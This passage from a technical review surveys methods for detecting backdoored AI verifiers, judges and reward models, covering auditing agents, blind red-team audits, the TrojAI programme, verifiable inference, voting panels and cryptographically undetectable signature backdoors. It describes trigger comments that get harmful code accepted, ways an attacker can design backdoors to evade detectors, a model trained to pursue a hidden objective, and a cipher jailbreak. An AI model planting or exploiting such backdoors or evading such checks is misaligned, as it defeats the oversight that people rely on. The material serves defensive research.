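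The authority doesn't have to guess the trigger, because these backdoors had a side effect: many poisoned models also assigned other unfamiliar images to the poisoned category. A model that had learned to label fruit as "horse" might also label furniture as "horse". A verifier that responds to one odd comment in a code change might not have this side effect. Berta and colleagues recommend using other detectors alongside theirs to catch fixed patterns.

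#### A provider who knows the test

Berta and colleagues also tested a provider who knows exactly how the authority measures distance. This provider trains a clean model, then trains the backdoor into a copy of it while penalising any difference between the two models' raw scores on normal images. The heavier the penalty, the less reliably the backdoor works.

Ordinary test images were much less useful against this provider. In a test on 50 new models that included both naive and adaptive attacks, the authority judged 74% of the models correctly using ordinary images and 86% using images generated from the suspect model. To generate these images, the authority works backwards from the model to find images that the model confidently places in a category but represents differently from normal members of that category. For a model with the fruit backdoor, the generated "horses" looked like fruit.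 The authority had 180 models of its own in this test, but it did almost as well with 28 (84% with generated images).

The best choice of images also depended on the task. On a face recognition task with ordinary training, generated images did barely better than guessing, and the training images worked best. An authority would therefore have to test the method on each new task before relying on it.

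#### Using the method on a verifier

The test costs about 100 times as much as training one model, although the authority can reuse its thresholds while the task stays secret. A provider who suspects a test can behave honestly that time. Nobody uses the model that the authority orders, so a pass is only indirect evidence about the models that other customers receive.

The company in the example could skip the disguise and run the comparison on its own verifier, because it supplied the training data and can specify the training method in the contract. It would have to fine-tune 28 verifiers, which may be affordable with LoRA and a few thousand examples. But nobody has shown that these distances work on language models. An accept/reject verifier also produces only two scores per input, while the image models produced ten or more, so the comparison would be based on much less information.

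### An AI agent that reads the data and questions the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a language model agent to check whether customers had used a company's public fine-tuning service to remove a chatbot's safety training. The agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, can read the fine-tuning data, question the chatbot as it was before and after fine-tuning, and run code. It can also give the chatbot a standard set of 330 harmful requests, adapted to the suspected attack if necessary. It then assigns a risk score from 0 to 10.

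The agent audited eight maliciously fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. It caught every attack at least once.

Reading the training data made the biggest difference. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that could only question the models caught 1.4% of the attacks, while one that could only read the data caught 23.1%. The data is so useful because the agent can use it to decide what to ask. In one audit, the agent worked out a cipher from the training examples, asked in cipher how to make a bomb, and decoded the chatbot's harmful answer. In another, it identified the exact string that switched off the safety training. It did worst on a model trained on lists of numbers from a misaligned model, the same kind of hidden transfer as in the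 owl experiment.

An auditing agent works well alongside replay, which can't detect poison in the declared data. An agent that read the data might notice it. If the trainer had hidden the poisoned examples from the agent, the agent would have to rely almost entirely on questioning the model, but a replay could then reveal that the trainer had hidden them.

An agent would need a different test for a verifier from the one Egler and colleagues used. They looked for chatbots that answer dangerous requests, and such answers are easy to recognise once they appear. A corrupted verifier gives wrong verdicts, which the agent can recognise only if it can work out the right verdicts itself.

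The headline figure also depends heavily on the threshold. When no false alarms were allowed, the agent caught only 6.2% of attacks with the full set of tools, but 45.3% with a smaller set that left out the code and data summary tools. The extra tools had helped the agent find real but minor weaknesses in the harmless models. Another version had ten agents audit each model independently and an eleventh review their findings. With only the data and the ability to ask questions, this group caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. For a company that can afford the extra audits, this result is more encouraging than the 56.2%.

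### How many alarms would be true

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but most verifiers are probably clean, and together they can produce more alarms than the corrupted ones. If *p* is the share of verifiers that are corrupted, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 1 verifier in 100 is corrupted and the agent performs as well on verifiers as it did on chatbots, then in a group of 10,000 verifiers it would flag 56 of the 100 corrupted ones and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones. About 36% of those 155 flags would be correct.

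An alarm raises the chance of corruption from 1% to 36%, which justifies an investigation but not an accusation against the trainer. A pass lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.4%, which gives a buyer little extra reassurance. These percentages depend on how common corruption is, which nobody knows. If 1 verifier in 10 were corrupted, 86% of alarms would be true, compared with only 5% if 1 in 1,000 were.

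The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because it comes from one alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. If the actual rate were 5%, only about 10% of the alarms in the original example would be correct.

A clean model that looks suspicious in one audit will probably look suspicious in the next. One of the harmless chatbots, fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, really did answer some harmful requests, and a second audit could easily find the same thing. Two alarms in a row would therefore raise the chance of corruption to less than the 97% expected if the errors were independent. It would be better to follow up an alarm with a different kind of evidence, such as a replay of the training.

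### Checking whether an update looks normal

A verifier that passes its first audit may become corrupted later, when the company retrains it on new examples. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) describes a test called MIST, which checks whether an update changed a model the way clean updates do.

MIST looks at the numbers that one of the model's last layers produces on clean inputs. For each category that the model can choose, it makes a histogram of these numbers, and it measures how far each histogram moves during an update. To learn what normal movement looks like, the defender splits some trusted data in half, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. The defender does this 15 times with different splits. MIST then compares a new update with these clean ones:

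*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* lists how far each category's histogram moved in the new update, *μ* is the average movement in the clean updates, and Σ describes how much those movements vary, separately and together. MIST flags the update if *D*² is above a threshold that only 1 in 1,000 clean updates should exceed. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on image classifiers, using four data sets and eight kinds of attack, and reported an average accuracy of 95%. According to their detailed results, it caught 286 of 320 poisoned updates (89%) and raised no false alarms on 40 clean ones. It did worst on a data set of faces, where it missed 23 of 80 attacks. The best of three older detectors was 75% accurate, but MIST had an advantage because only it uses a trusted earlier version of the model.

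When Pasini and colleagues fine-tuned the models once more on clean data before the test, without recalibrating MIST, its accuracy fell to 89%. MIST still caught 297 of 320 attacks, but it now flagged 6 of the 40 clean models. (These counts correct the order of the column headings in the published table, because the totals add up only that way.) With a false alarm rate of 15%, and 1 update in 100 corrupted, only about 6% of alarms would be true. A company that used MIST should therefore recalibrate it after every update it accepts. Even the original result of no false alarms in 40 is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 7%.

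MIST seems best suited to routine updates of a verifier that the company has already checked, such as retraining a guardrail to recognise new jailbreaks. It would be less useful for the outside trainer's first delivery, because the earlier version would then be a general language model, which does a different job and whose training data the company probably doesn't have. MIST also needs access to the model's internal values, so it wouldn't work on a verifier that the company can reach only over the internet.

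### Audits where one team hides the behaviour

In the tests above, the same researchers chose both the attacks and the detectors, so they may have unintentionally tuned one to the other. In a blind audit, a "red team" plants a behaviour in a model, and a separate "blue team" looks for it without knowing what it is.

#### Picking the corrupted model out of a pair

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, ran six blind-audit rounds between a red team and a blue team. In most rounds, the blue team received two similar models and had to decide which one the red team had tampered with. The red team also prepared hints to imitate the clues that users or auditors might find in practice.

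In the first round, the models were image classifiers, and the corrupted ones labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The most successful method nudged each image in the direction that most increased a model's error and compared the two models' performance on the altered images. It identified the corrupted model 82% of the time without a useful hint, and every time once the red team revealed that the poisoned data contained too many trucks. It never recovered the triangle, so the blue team knew which model to reject but not how an attacker would have used it. Adding random noise to the images instead identified the corrupted model 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

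The blue team had more trouble with language models, even when it had the weights. In one round, the red team had fine-tuned a model to generate claims that incurable diseases could be cured. The blue team noticed that only one of the two models had LoRA layers, which was an accident of how the red team had built it. It didn't identify the false medical claims, though it noticed that the model's stories about cancer patients tended to have happy endings. In another round, it discovered with a few hints that a model was promoting a brand of laundry detergent. It needed very strong hints to discover that a third model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. Its clearest success without hints was extracting secret instructions from a model, but those were in the model's prompt and didn't come from its training.

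The 82% isn't comparable with the other methods' detection rates because the blue team knew that exactly one model in each pair was corrupted. A company that buys a verifier doesn't know whether it is corrupted, and rarely has an uncorrupted version to compare it with.

#### Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, gave four teams the same model to investigate. The model had learned which behaviors reward models score highly, and the researchers had trained it to produce those behaviors even when they made its answers worse. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found this hidden objective. They used several methods, including searches of the training data, carefully designed questions, and a sparse autoencoder like the one Shi and colleagues used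 on reward models. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the objective.

The result fits Egler and colleagues' later finding that their agent caught few attacks until it could read the data. They took the idea for the agent from this exercise but made the task harder in one respect, because the agent also had to decide whether there was anything to find. Anthropic's teams already knew there was, so the exercise didn't measure false alarms.

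Both results suggest that a buyer should negotiate for access to the training data before signing the contract. A trainer who supplies only a web interface to the verifier leaves auditors in the weakest position.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest set of blind tests comes from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) The evaluators trained 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models included image classifiers, language models with up to 9 billion parameters, agents that play simple games, and malware detectors.

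Research teams built detectors using a public set of models, then submitted their software to NIST, which ran it on other models that the teams never saw. NIST cut the software off from the internet during each test so it couldn't send back information about the hidden models. The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a buyer would still have to choose one and work out how many false alarms to expect.

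#### Malware detectors

In one round, the models were small neural networks that judged whether PDF files were malicious from 135 measurements, such as the number of pages. The evaluators chose between 3 and 30 of the most influential measurements and set them to particular values in some of the harmless training files. They did not change the labels, so someone reading the training data would have found no wrong ones. The poisoned detectors learned to associate those values with harmless files, so an attacker could disguise a malicious file by giving it the same values.

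One team's method detected these backdoors with an AUC of up to 0.99. It measured each input feature's influence on the model's decision and looked for any that had too much. This is the strongest result for anything resembling a verifier, but the networks had only 2 to 7 layers, so it may not carry over to a judge with billions of parameters.

Another round used detectors of malicious Android apps. While designing it, the evaluators tried some existing methods, and the best had an AUC of 0.87 overall. Against one way of choosing the trigger, its AUC was only 0.62. A method with a good average can therefore have a serious weakness, and an attacker who knows which method a buyer uses can choose a trigger that exploits it.

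#### What worked and what failed

The teams settled on two main approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models, especially when the team had reference models. Trigger inversion is the kind of trigger search that Tong and colleagues ruled out for judges. It takes much more computing time but was arguably the most successful, particularly on larger models.

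A reference model made weight analysis much easier. When all the models in a round started from the same public model, a team could subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. The evaluators trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to deny the teams this advantage. The company in the example has this advantage because its verifier started from a freely available base model. The advantage would be smaller if the base model already contained the backdoor, because subtracting its weights would remove the evidence.

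False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted backdoor. An alarm caused by such a shortcut reveals a real flaw but is only weak evidence of sabotage, as with the strings that make untampered models fail.

Many detectors also fit the peculiarities of a particular round. They worked well on new model designs but were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the benefit was less consistent on a final set of hidden models.

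Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. In a 2024 round, four teams' detectors nevertheless perfectly separated clean language models from backdoored ones, but the round had only 12 test models, and the triggers were fixed phrases. The warning is mainly about larger models and subtler triggers, such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, where there are too many possibilities to search.

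Removing a backdoor was also much harder in language models than in image classifiers. The programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack it eliminated by the share of the model's normal performance it preserved. The best method for image classifiers scored 0.97 out of 1, while the top entry on a published leaderboard for language models scored 0.52. Even a successful repair did not guarantee that the backdoor was completely gone.

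### Planted backdoors may be easier to find

In all these tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew the right answers and could calculate detection rates. But those rates apply only to backdoors like the planted ones, and researchers tend to plant strong ones. For example, for a backdoored model to qualify for TrojAI's 2024 language model round, each of its triggers had to work more than 95% of the time.

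The evaluators later tested the four perfect detectors on models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. A buyer can't assume that either result will hold for a verifier.

Even a weak backdoor could corrupt a verifier. If a trigger comment got harmful code accepted only 20% of the time, an attacker who submitted five different versions would have a 67% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the verdicts were independent. The company could make this harder by limiting resubmissions and examining code that the verifier has rejected several times.

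Detection results also depend on small choices in how researchers design the test backdoor. In another TrojAI experiment, the evaluators trained simple classifiers to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a backdoor was active. The average AUC was 0.998 when the model had learned to give the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. An attacker who wanted to avoid this kind of detector could choose the second design. The evaluators also already knew the triggers, which a buyer would not.

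A detector's failures are more informative than its successes. A detector that misses strong, simple backdoors is unlikely to catch a careful attacker, but even if it finds them all, it may still miss a backdoor designed to evade it. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems, and not to rely on any single safeguard. They also recommend checking where models and data came from, filtering inputs, and watching for unusual behaviour once a model is in use.

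## Re-checking verdicts with a panel of verifier models

Once a verifier is in use, each verdict raises the questions of whether the model that the auditors examined produced it and whether that model is clean. Cryptography can largely answer the first question. For the second, the company can give the same item to a panel of several verifier models and compare their verdicts. Unlike the committees that replay training, the panel judges the item itself.

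### Did the committed model produce this verdict?

This question matters most when someone else runs the verifier. A provider could pass an audit with a clean model and then use a different one for customers.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, describe a network in which strangers' GPUs run a language model together. One machine produces the answer and others check it. Wang and colleagues call the others "verifiers", but "checkers" is clearer because they repeat a calculation and don't judge any content. The protocol works roughly as follows:

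1. A random draw that anyone can audit decides which machine runs the model and which ones check it.
2. The first machine runs the model and publishes Merkle roots of its hidden states, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next.
3. Each checker runs the same model on the finished text and publishes a Merkle root of its own hidden states. Only then does it receive the first machine's numbers.
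4. Each checker compares the two sets, allowing for small hardware differences, and commits to a yes-or-no result.
5. A second random draw picks positions in the hidden states, and each checker has to open its own values there. A checker that skipped the calculation would have nothing valid to open.
6. The checkers reveal their results, and the majority decides.

In tests on ten machines with a 7-billion-parameter model, this method caught over 99.8% of each of four kinds of cheating, usually within three seconds: running a compressed model, stopping early, faking the answer with a smaller model, and approving work without checking it. When an Apple and an NVIDIA machine both ran the correct model, 2,801 of 3,584 hidden values matched closely, compared with 712 when one machine ran a compressed version.

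The paper's claim that a single honest checker is enough needs qualifying. It assumes that the checker could submit a zero-knowledge proof of the error, but the prototype doesn't appear to include such proofs, and the ordinary rule is a majority vote. If 30% of machines are dishonest and three check each answer, all three will be dishonest 2.7% of the time, but at least two, a majority, will be dishonest 21.6% of the time.

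The second claim is that checking takes about 1% as much compute as running the model. In the published timings, the checks take 3.5% of the time spent on each request. They are fast because a checker can process a finished answer all at once, while the original machine had to write it one token at a time. A verifier that reads a long code change and answers "accept" writes very little, so checking its verdict would take about as much compute as producing it.

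Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid repeating the whole calculation. The server commits to every activation, the number that each artificial neuron produces. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer and checks that its activation follows from those of the neurons that feed into it:

*a*ⱼ = φ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ )

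Here *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation, *a*ᵢ are the activations that feed into it, *w*ᵢⱼ are the committed model's weights and φ is a fixed function. The client then picks one of those earlier neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated neurons, but found that two models' activations usually differ only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often pass. A complete path also ends at the input, which the server can't fake.

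This takes the server milliseconds, compared with around 15 minutes for a full zero-knowledge proof on a 13-billion-parameter language model. The guarantee is weaker because it covers only a server that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. All attempts to forge the activations of an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model failed, but this is experimental evidence, not a proof.

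A backdoored verifier would pass both checks if the server ran it faithfully. In *VeriLLM*, the checkers hold copies of the same weights, so they have the same backdoor and reproduce the same hidden states. Anchuri and colleagues' client compares the activations with the committed weights, whatever those weights contain. They say that they start from "an already correctly trained model". The methods are still useful after an audit, because they make it hard for the provider to replace the audited model.

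### Voting without copying

If the weights themselves may be corrupt, running them again won't help, and the company needs verdicts from other models. When different parties run those models, a lazy one could save money by waiting for the others and repeating the majority's verdict. Commit-then-reveal voting prevents this. *TRUST* (2026), a design in which paid voters pass or fail parts of a model's reasoning, uses these steps:

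1. Each voter reaches a verdict *v* and draws a random number *r*.
2. Before a deadline, each voter publishes the hash *c* = H(*v* ‖ *r*).
3. After the deadline, each voter publishes *v* and *r*.
4. Anyone can recompute the hash. If it doesn't match *c*, the vote doesn't count.
5. A voter who committed but refuses to reveal loses a deposit. Otherwise voters could wait to see the other verdicts and withdraw if they were about to lose.

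The random number keeps the verdict hidden, as in the commitments described earlier. However, the formula lets a voter skip the check by copying another voter's hash and then its opening. Including each voter's identity in the hashed data would prevent this.

Committing to scores early can also remove some biases. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which seven language models scored three others on 58 questions. When the judges knew which model had written an answer, their scores shifted significantly on geopolitically sensitive questions but negligibly on factual ones. The paper therefore proposes a protocol in which judges commit to their scores before learning which model wrote each answer. This could block a backdoor triggered by an author's name, but not one triggered by something in the answer, as in the poisoned judges described earlier.

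Commit-then-reveal also can't stop verifiers from privately agreeing on a verdict beforehand. If two verifiers learned the same backdoor in training, they will give the same wrong verdict without communicating.

### Paying for honest work

A verifier that can't copy other votes might still guess. When nearly every item is fine, a paid verifier can earn almost as much by always answering "fine" as by checking. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, call this the verifier's dilemma. When checks work, nobody cheats, so verifiers no longer have a reason to check.

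Rewarding voters for matching the majority doesn't solve this, because they could all vote "fine". *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a voting scheme based on the scores that evaluators expect each other to give, but acknowledges that these expectations alone don't guarantee truthful scores.

Peer prediction is a more careful way to reward honest work when nobody knows the right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies it to evaluating language models, traces the method to work by Miller and colleagues in 2005. It assumes that someone who has really examined an item can better predict what other honest examiners will report. Zhao and colleagues combine this with planted items, which give verifiers something to find even when nobody is cheating. Each verifier's reward depends on how its report compares with the others'.

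Suppose one item in five has a planted flaw, and the scheme pays a verifier as follows:

| | Peer reports "fine" | Peer reports "flawed" |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reports "fine" | gains $1 | loses $5 |
| Verifier reports "flawed" | loses $1 | gains $1 |

If the peer is honest and spots every flaw, a verifier that always answers "fine" loses an average of 20 cents per item (0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $5). One that always answers "flawed" loses 60 cents. A verifier that checks each item as accurately as the peer gains $1 minus its computing costs. The payments depend only on the two reports, so the organiser doesn't need to know which items were flawed.

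The method depends on several assumptions:

- Each verifier expects the others to be honest.
- The verifiers' observations are independent once the true state of the item is fixed.
- The designer knows roughly how common each kind of item is and how often verifiers spot it.
- Only a small share of the verifiers are malicious or colluding.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit for the last assumption:

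number of rogue verifiers ≤ δ(*n* − 1) / 2*N*

Here *n* is the number of verifiers, *N* is the largest payment or penalty, and δ is the safety margin. A verifier gains at least δ by working honestly and loses at least δ under any other strategy. In the example, *N* is $5 and δ is 20 cents if computing costs are below 80 cents, so the guarantee covers only one rogue verifier in a group of 51. With a better payment table, it would cover more, and Zhao and colleagues use linear programming to find one. Their guarantee doesn't cover colluders who pool what they have observed.

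A backdoored verifier does the work and reports what it finds, but its finding is wrong when the trigger is present, so the problem isn't one of motivation. If only one verifier on the panel has the backdoor, it will lose $5 each time an honest peer disagrees, and those losses might draw attention to it. If all of them have the same backdoor, each will earn $1 for accepting the attacker's item.

A company that runs all the models itself has little need for peer prediction or commit-then-reveal, because it can keep the models separate and knows which flaws it planted.

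### How much a panel should help

Suppose the company has five verifiers, and each misses 10% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses a bad change only when at least three of them miss it:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

The panel therefore misses 0.86% of bad changes, less than a tenth of what one verifier misses.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all five inherited the same backdoor. The attacker's triggered changes then get through with probability

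0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. Adding more verifiers barely helps if the same 5% risk applies to all of them. With eleven verifiers, independent errors would cause only 0.03% of bad changes to slip through, but the overall figure for triggered changes would still be just over 5%.

The 5.8% is an average over panels that the company might have bought. Each panel either has the shared backdoor and accepts every triggered change, or doesn't have it and misses 0.86%. The company can't tell which kind it has from the panel's accuracy on ordinary changes.

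The 5% is only an illustration, but the five verifiers could come to share a backdoor in several ways. They might start from the same compromised base model. Or they might come from separate trainers who all used the company's own labelled changes, including the 300 that a disgruntled engineer had mislabelled.

If only some of the verifiers have the backdoor, the voting rule greatly affects how often a triggered bad change gets through. The table shows this rate when each clean verifier independently misses 10% of bad changes.

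| Backdoored verifiers out of five | Majority vote | All five must accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 1% |
| 4 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Requiring all five to accept is much safer, but it also rejects more good changes. If each verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good changes, a majority vote rejects about 0.1% of them, while the unanimous rule rejects 22.6%. For a safety-critical system, it might be worth paying engineers to review the rejected changes by hand.

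### Do verifiers make the same mistakes?

Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the majority's output wins. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 programs that different people had written for the same task. According to Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, each version went through a million tests, and many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions did not fail independently on this problem. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal.

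Language models have even more in common than those programs, because many learn from similar data and some share a base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the figure by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for these factors.

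It can be hard to choose independent verifiers. For example, a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related, so a buyer who chose both for diversity might have ended up with nearly the same model twice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree often even if they are unrelated. Their measure is

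κ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

where *c*ₒ is the observed agreement, based on the probability each model gives to each answer, and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Unrelated models score about 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. Across 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues warn that shared mistakes could undermine panels of judges. Their results are correlations,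 so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores.

For a verifier that can only accept or reject, what matters is how often two verifiers are wrong about the same item. Two 2026 papers measured this for judges and converted it into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

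*SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. With the same average correlation of 0.36, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than three. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still did better than any single judge.

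Suppose each of the five verifiers still misses 10% of bad changes, but their errors have a correlation of 0.39. If the errors correlate because the five sometimes act as a single verifier, the majority misses 4.4% of bad changes. If they correlate because some changes are harder than others for all five, a standard model (the beta-binomial) gives 7.4%. Both rates are far higher than the 0.86% for independent errors, and neither accounts for sabotage.

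These measurements all concern accidental errors, and none estimates how often verifiers share a backdoor. A shared base model or shared data could cause both correlated errors and a shared backdoor, so the company should prefer verifiers with different origins. But a low error correlation on ordinary items wouldn't rule out a common trigger.

### Panels with bad members

Many panels average their members' scores, which lets one bad judge pull the result a long way. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores:

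ŷ = the *z* that minimises ‖*z* − *y*₁‖ + ‖*z* − *y*₂‖ + … + ‖*z* − *y*ₙ‖

Each *y* is one judge's list of scores for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. With a single score and an odd number of judges, the result is the ordinary median. If two clean judges score a bad answer 1 and 2 and a backdoored judge scores it 5, the average is 2.7 and the median is 2. If two of the three judges have the backdoor and the scores are 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5.

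Acharya and colleagues scored three public data sets with 13 judges, grouped some of them into panels of three, and replaced between 0% and 50% of the individual scores with bad ones. The size of the benefit depended on the kind of corruption:

- **Scores pushed at random to the top or bottom of the scale.** With 30% of scores corrupted, one small panel's typical error was 1.18 using the geometric median and about 1.45 using the average. A single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption.
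- **Zeros or reversed scores.** The two methods did about equally well.
- **Wildly wrong numbers.** In the most extreme case, the average's error was 4,951 and the geometric median's was 9.2.
- **No corruption.** The geometric median was at most 6.4% worse than the average.

The first result is the most relevant to verifiers. The out-of-range numbers make the largest difference, but the test used a scale of 0 to 4, so a one-line range check would have rejected them. An error of 9.2 is useless too, since it is more than twice the width of the scale.

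Acharya and colleagues also tested a kind of corruption that is easier to withstand than a backdoor. They corrupted scores at random, so at a 30% rate, two or more of the three judges were bad on only about 22% of items. A shared backdoor would corrupt all the affected judges on the same items, which the attacker chooses. For accept/reject verifiers, the method adds nothing to majority voting, because the median of an odd number of yes-or-no verdicts is the majority verdict.

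In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) used models that really were malicious, although the models answered questions together and didn't judge others' work. They combined five specialist versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a sixth that gave wrong or unsafe answers. They made the sixth model malicious in four ways: prompting it, altering its internal activity, fine-tuning it on bad answers, and using reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed. They tried eight ways of combining the models on ten data sets.

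The damage depended mostly on how much one model could influence the answer. Average performance fell most, by up to 35%, in systems that chose a single model to answer each question. When the models debated in text, which is closer to a panel, it fell by at most 4.8%. It did not fall when the system averaged the models' predictions for each next token. Individual results were noisy, and adding the malicious model sometimes improved a score.

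Performance fell much further when the pool contained more malicious models. With five, it fell by 88.0% on a safety test and by 58.9% on school mathematics. Malicious models that all behaved the same way also did more damage than a varied group, so a backdoor shared by panel members may be especially harmful.

Yang and colleagues tested a defence in which another model scored the other models' first answers and excluded the lowest scorers. Across all the defences they tried, the systems recovered about 95% of their original performance on average. Using a supervising model worked somewhat better than having the models vote out suspicious members. Safety was the hardest area, where recovery averaged 89% on one test and was about 75% in the worst case.

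These recovery rates are probably too optimistic for a backdoored verifier. The malicious models misbehaved openly, so their first answers exposed them, while a backdoored model would behave normally until the trigger appeared. The defence also had an advantage in one test, because one of the two supervisors was the reward model whose reversed scores had trained the malicious model, so it was bound to give that model's answers low scores. The other supervisor did about as well without this advantage. The supervisor is itself a verifier, so someone also has to check that it has not been corrupted.

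### What disagreement and agreement prove

If a change is either safe or unsafe and two verifiers give opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong. This conclusion doesn't depend on trusting either verifier, but it doesn't show which one is wrong or why. Disagreement is also common among uncorrupted verifiers. Five that each independently miss 10% of bad changes will disagree on about 41% of those changes.

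A pattern of disagreements is more informative. If one verifier accepts five bad changes that all contain the same odd comment, and the other four reject them, coincidence is unlikely, because a clean verifier with independent errors would miss all five only once in 100,000 times. The company can then remove the comment and run the verifier again. If the verdicts change to "reject", the comment was affecting them. That would justify taking the verifier out of use, though a clean model can also learn a bad shortcut. To find out whether someone planted the behaviour, the company could search the committed training data for the comment and replay the relevant training steps.

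Agreement proves much less. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the judges were either all right or all wrong on 341 items, and they were all wrong on 15% of those. A panel that could only accept or reject would have been unanimous on all 341. Agreement on items without the trigger is even weaker evidence that the verifiers have no backdoors.

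## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The detectors described so far missed some backdoors, and cryptographers have proved that no detector can find every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Nobody has tried the backdoors from these proofs on a judge, guardrail or reward model. But an accept/reject verifier is a classifier, so proofs about all classifiers apply to it.

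### A signature as the trigger

The main results come from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The firm plans to tell applicants, for a fee, which minor details to change to get their loans approved.

One of their backdoors uses a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The signer creates a secret key and a matching public key, then uses the secret key to produce a signature that is valid only for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but can't practically forge one for a new message, even after seeing many valid signatures.

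The dishonest trainer starts with a clean classifier *h* and treats each input as a message *m* followed by a possible signature σ. It then adds a signature check that runs alongside *h*:

*h̃*(*m*, σ) = the attacker's verdict, if σ is a valid signature of *m*

*h̃*(*m*, σ) = *h*(*m*, σ), otherwise

In a code change, σ could be a long, random-looking comment. The trainer could sell a valid comment to anyone who wants a harmful change accepted. Blocking that comment afterwards wouldn't help, because the next change would come with a different one.

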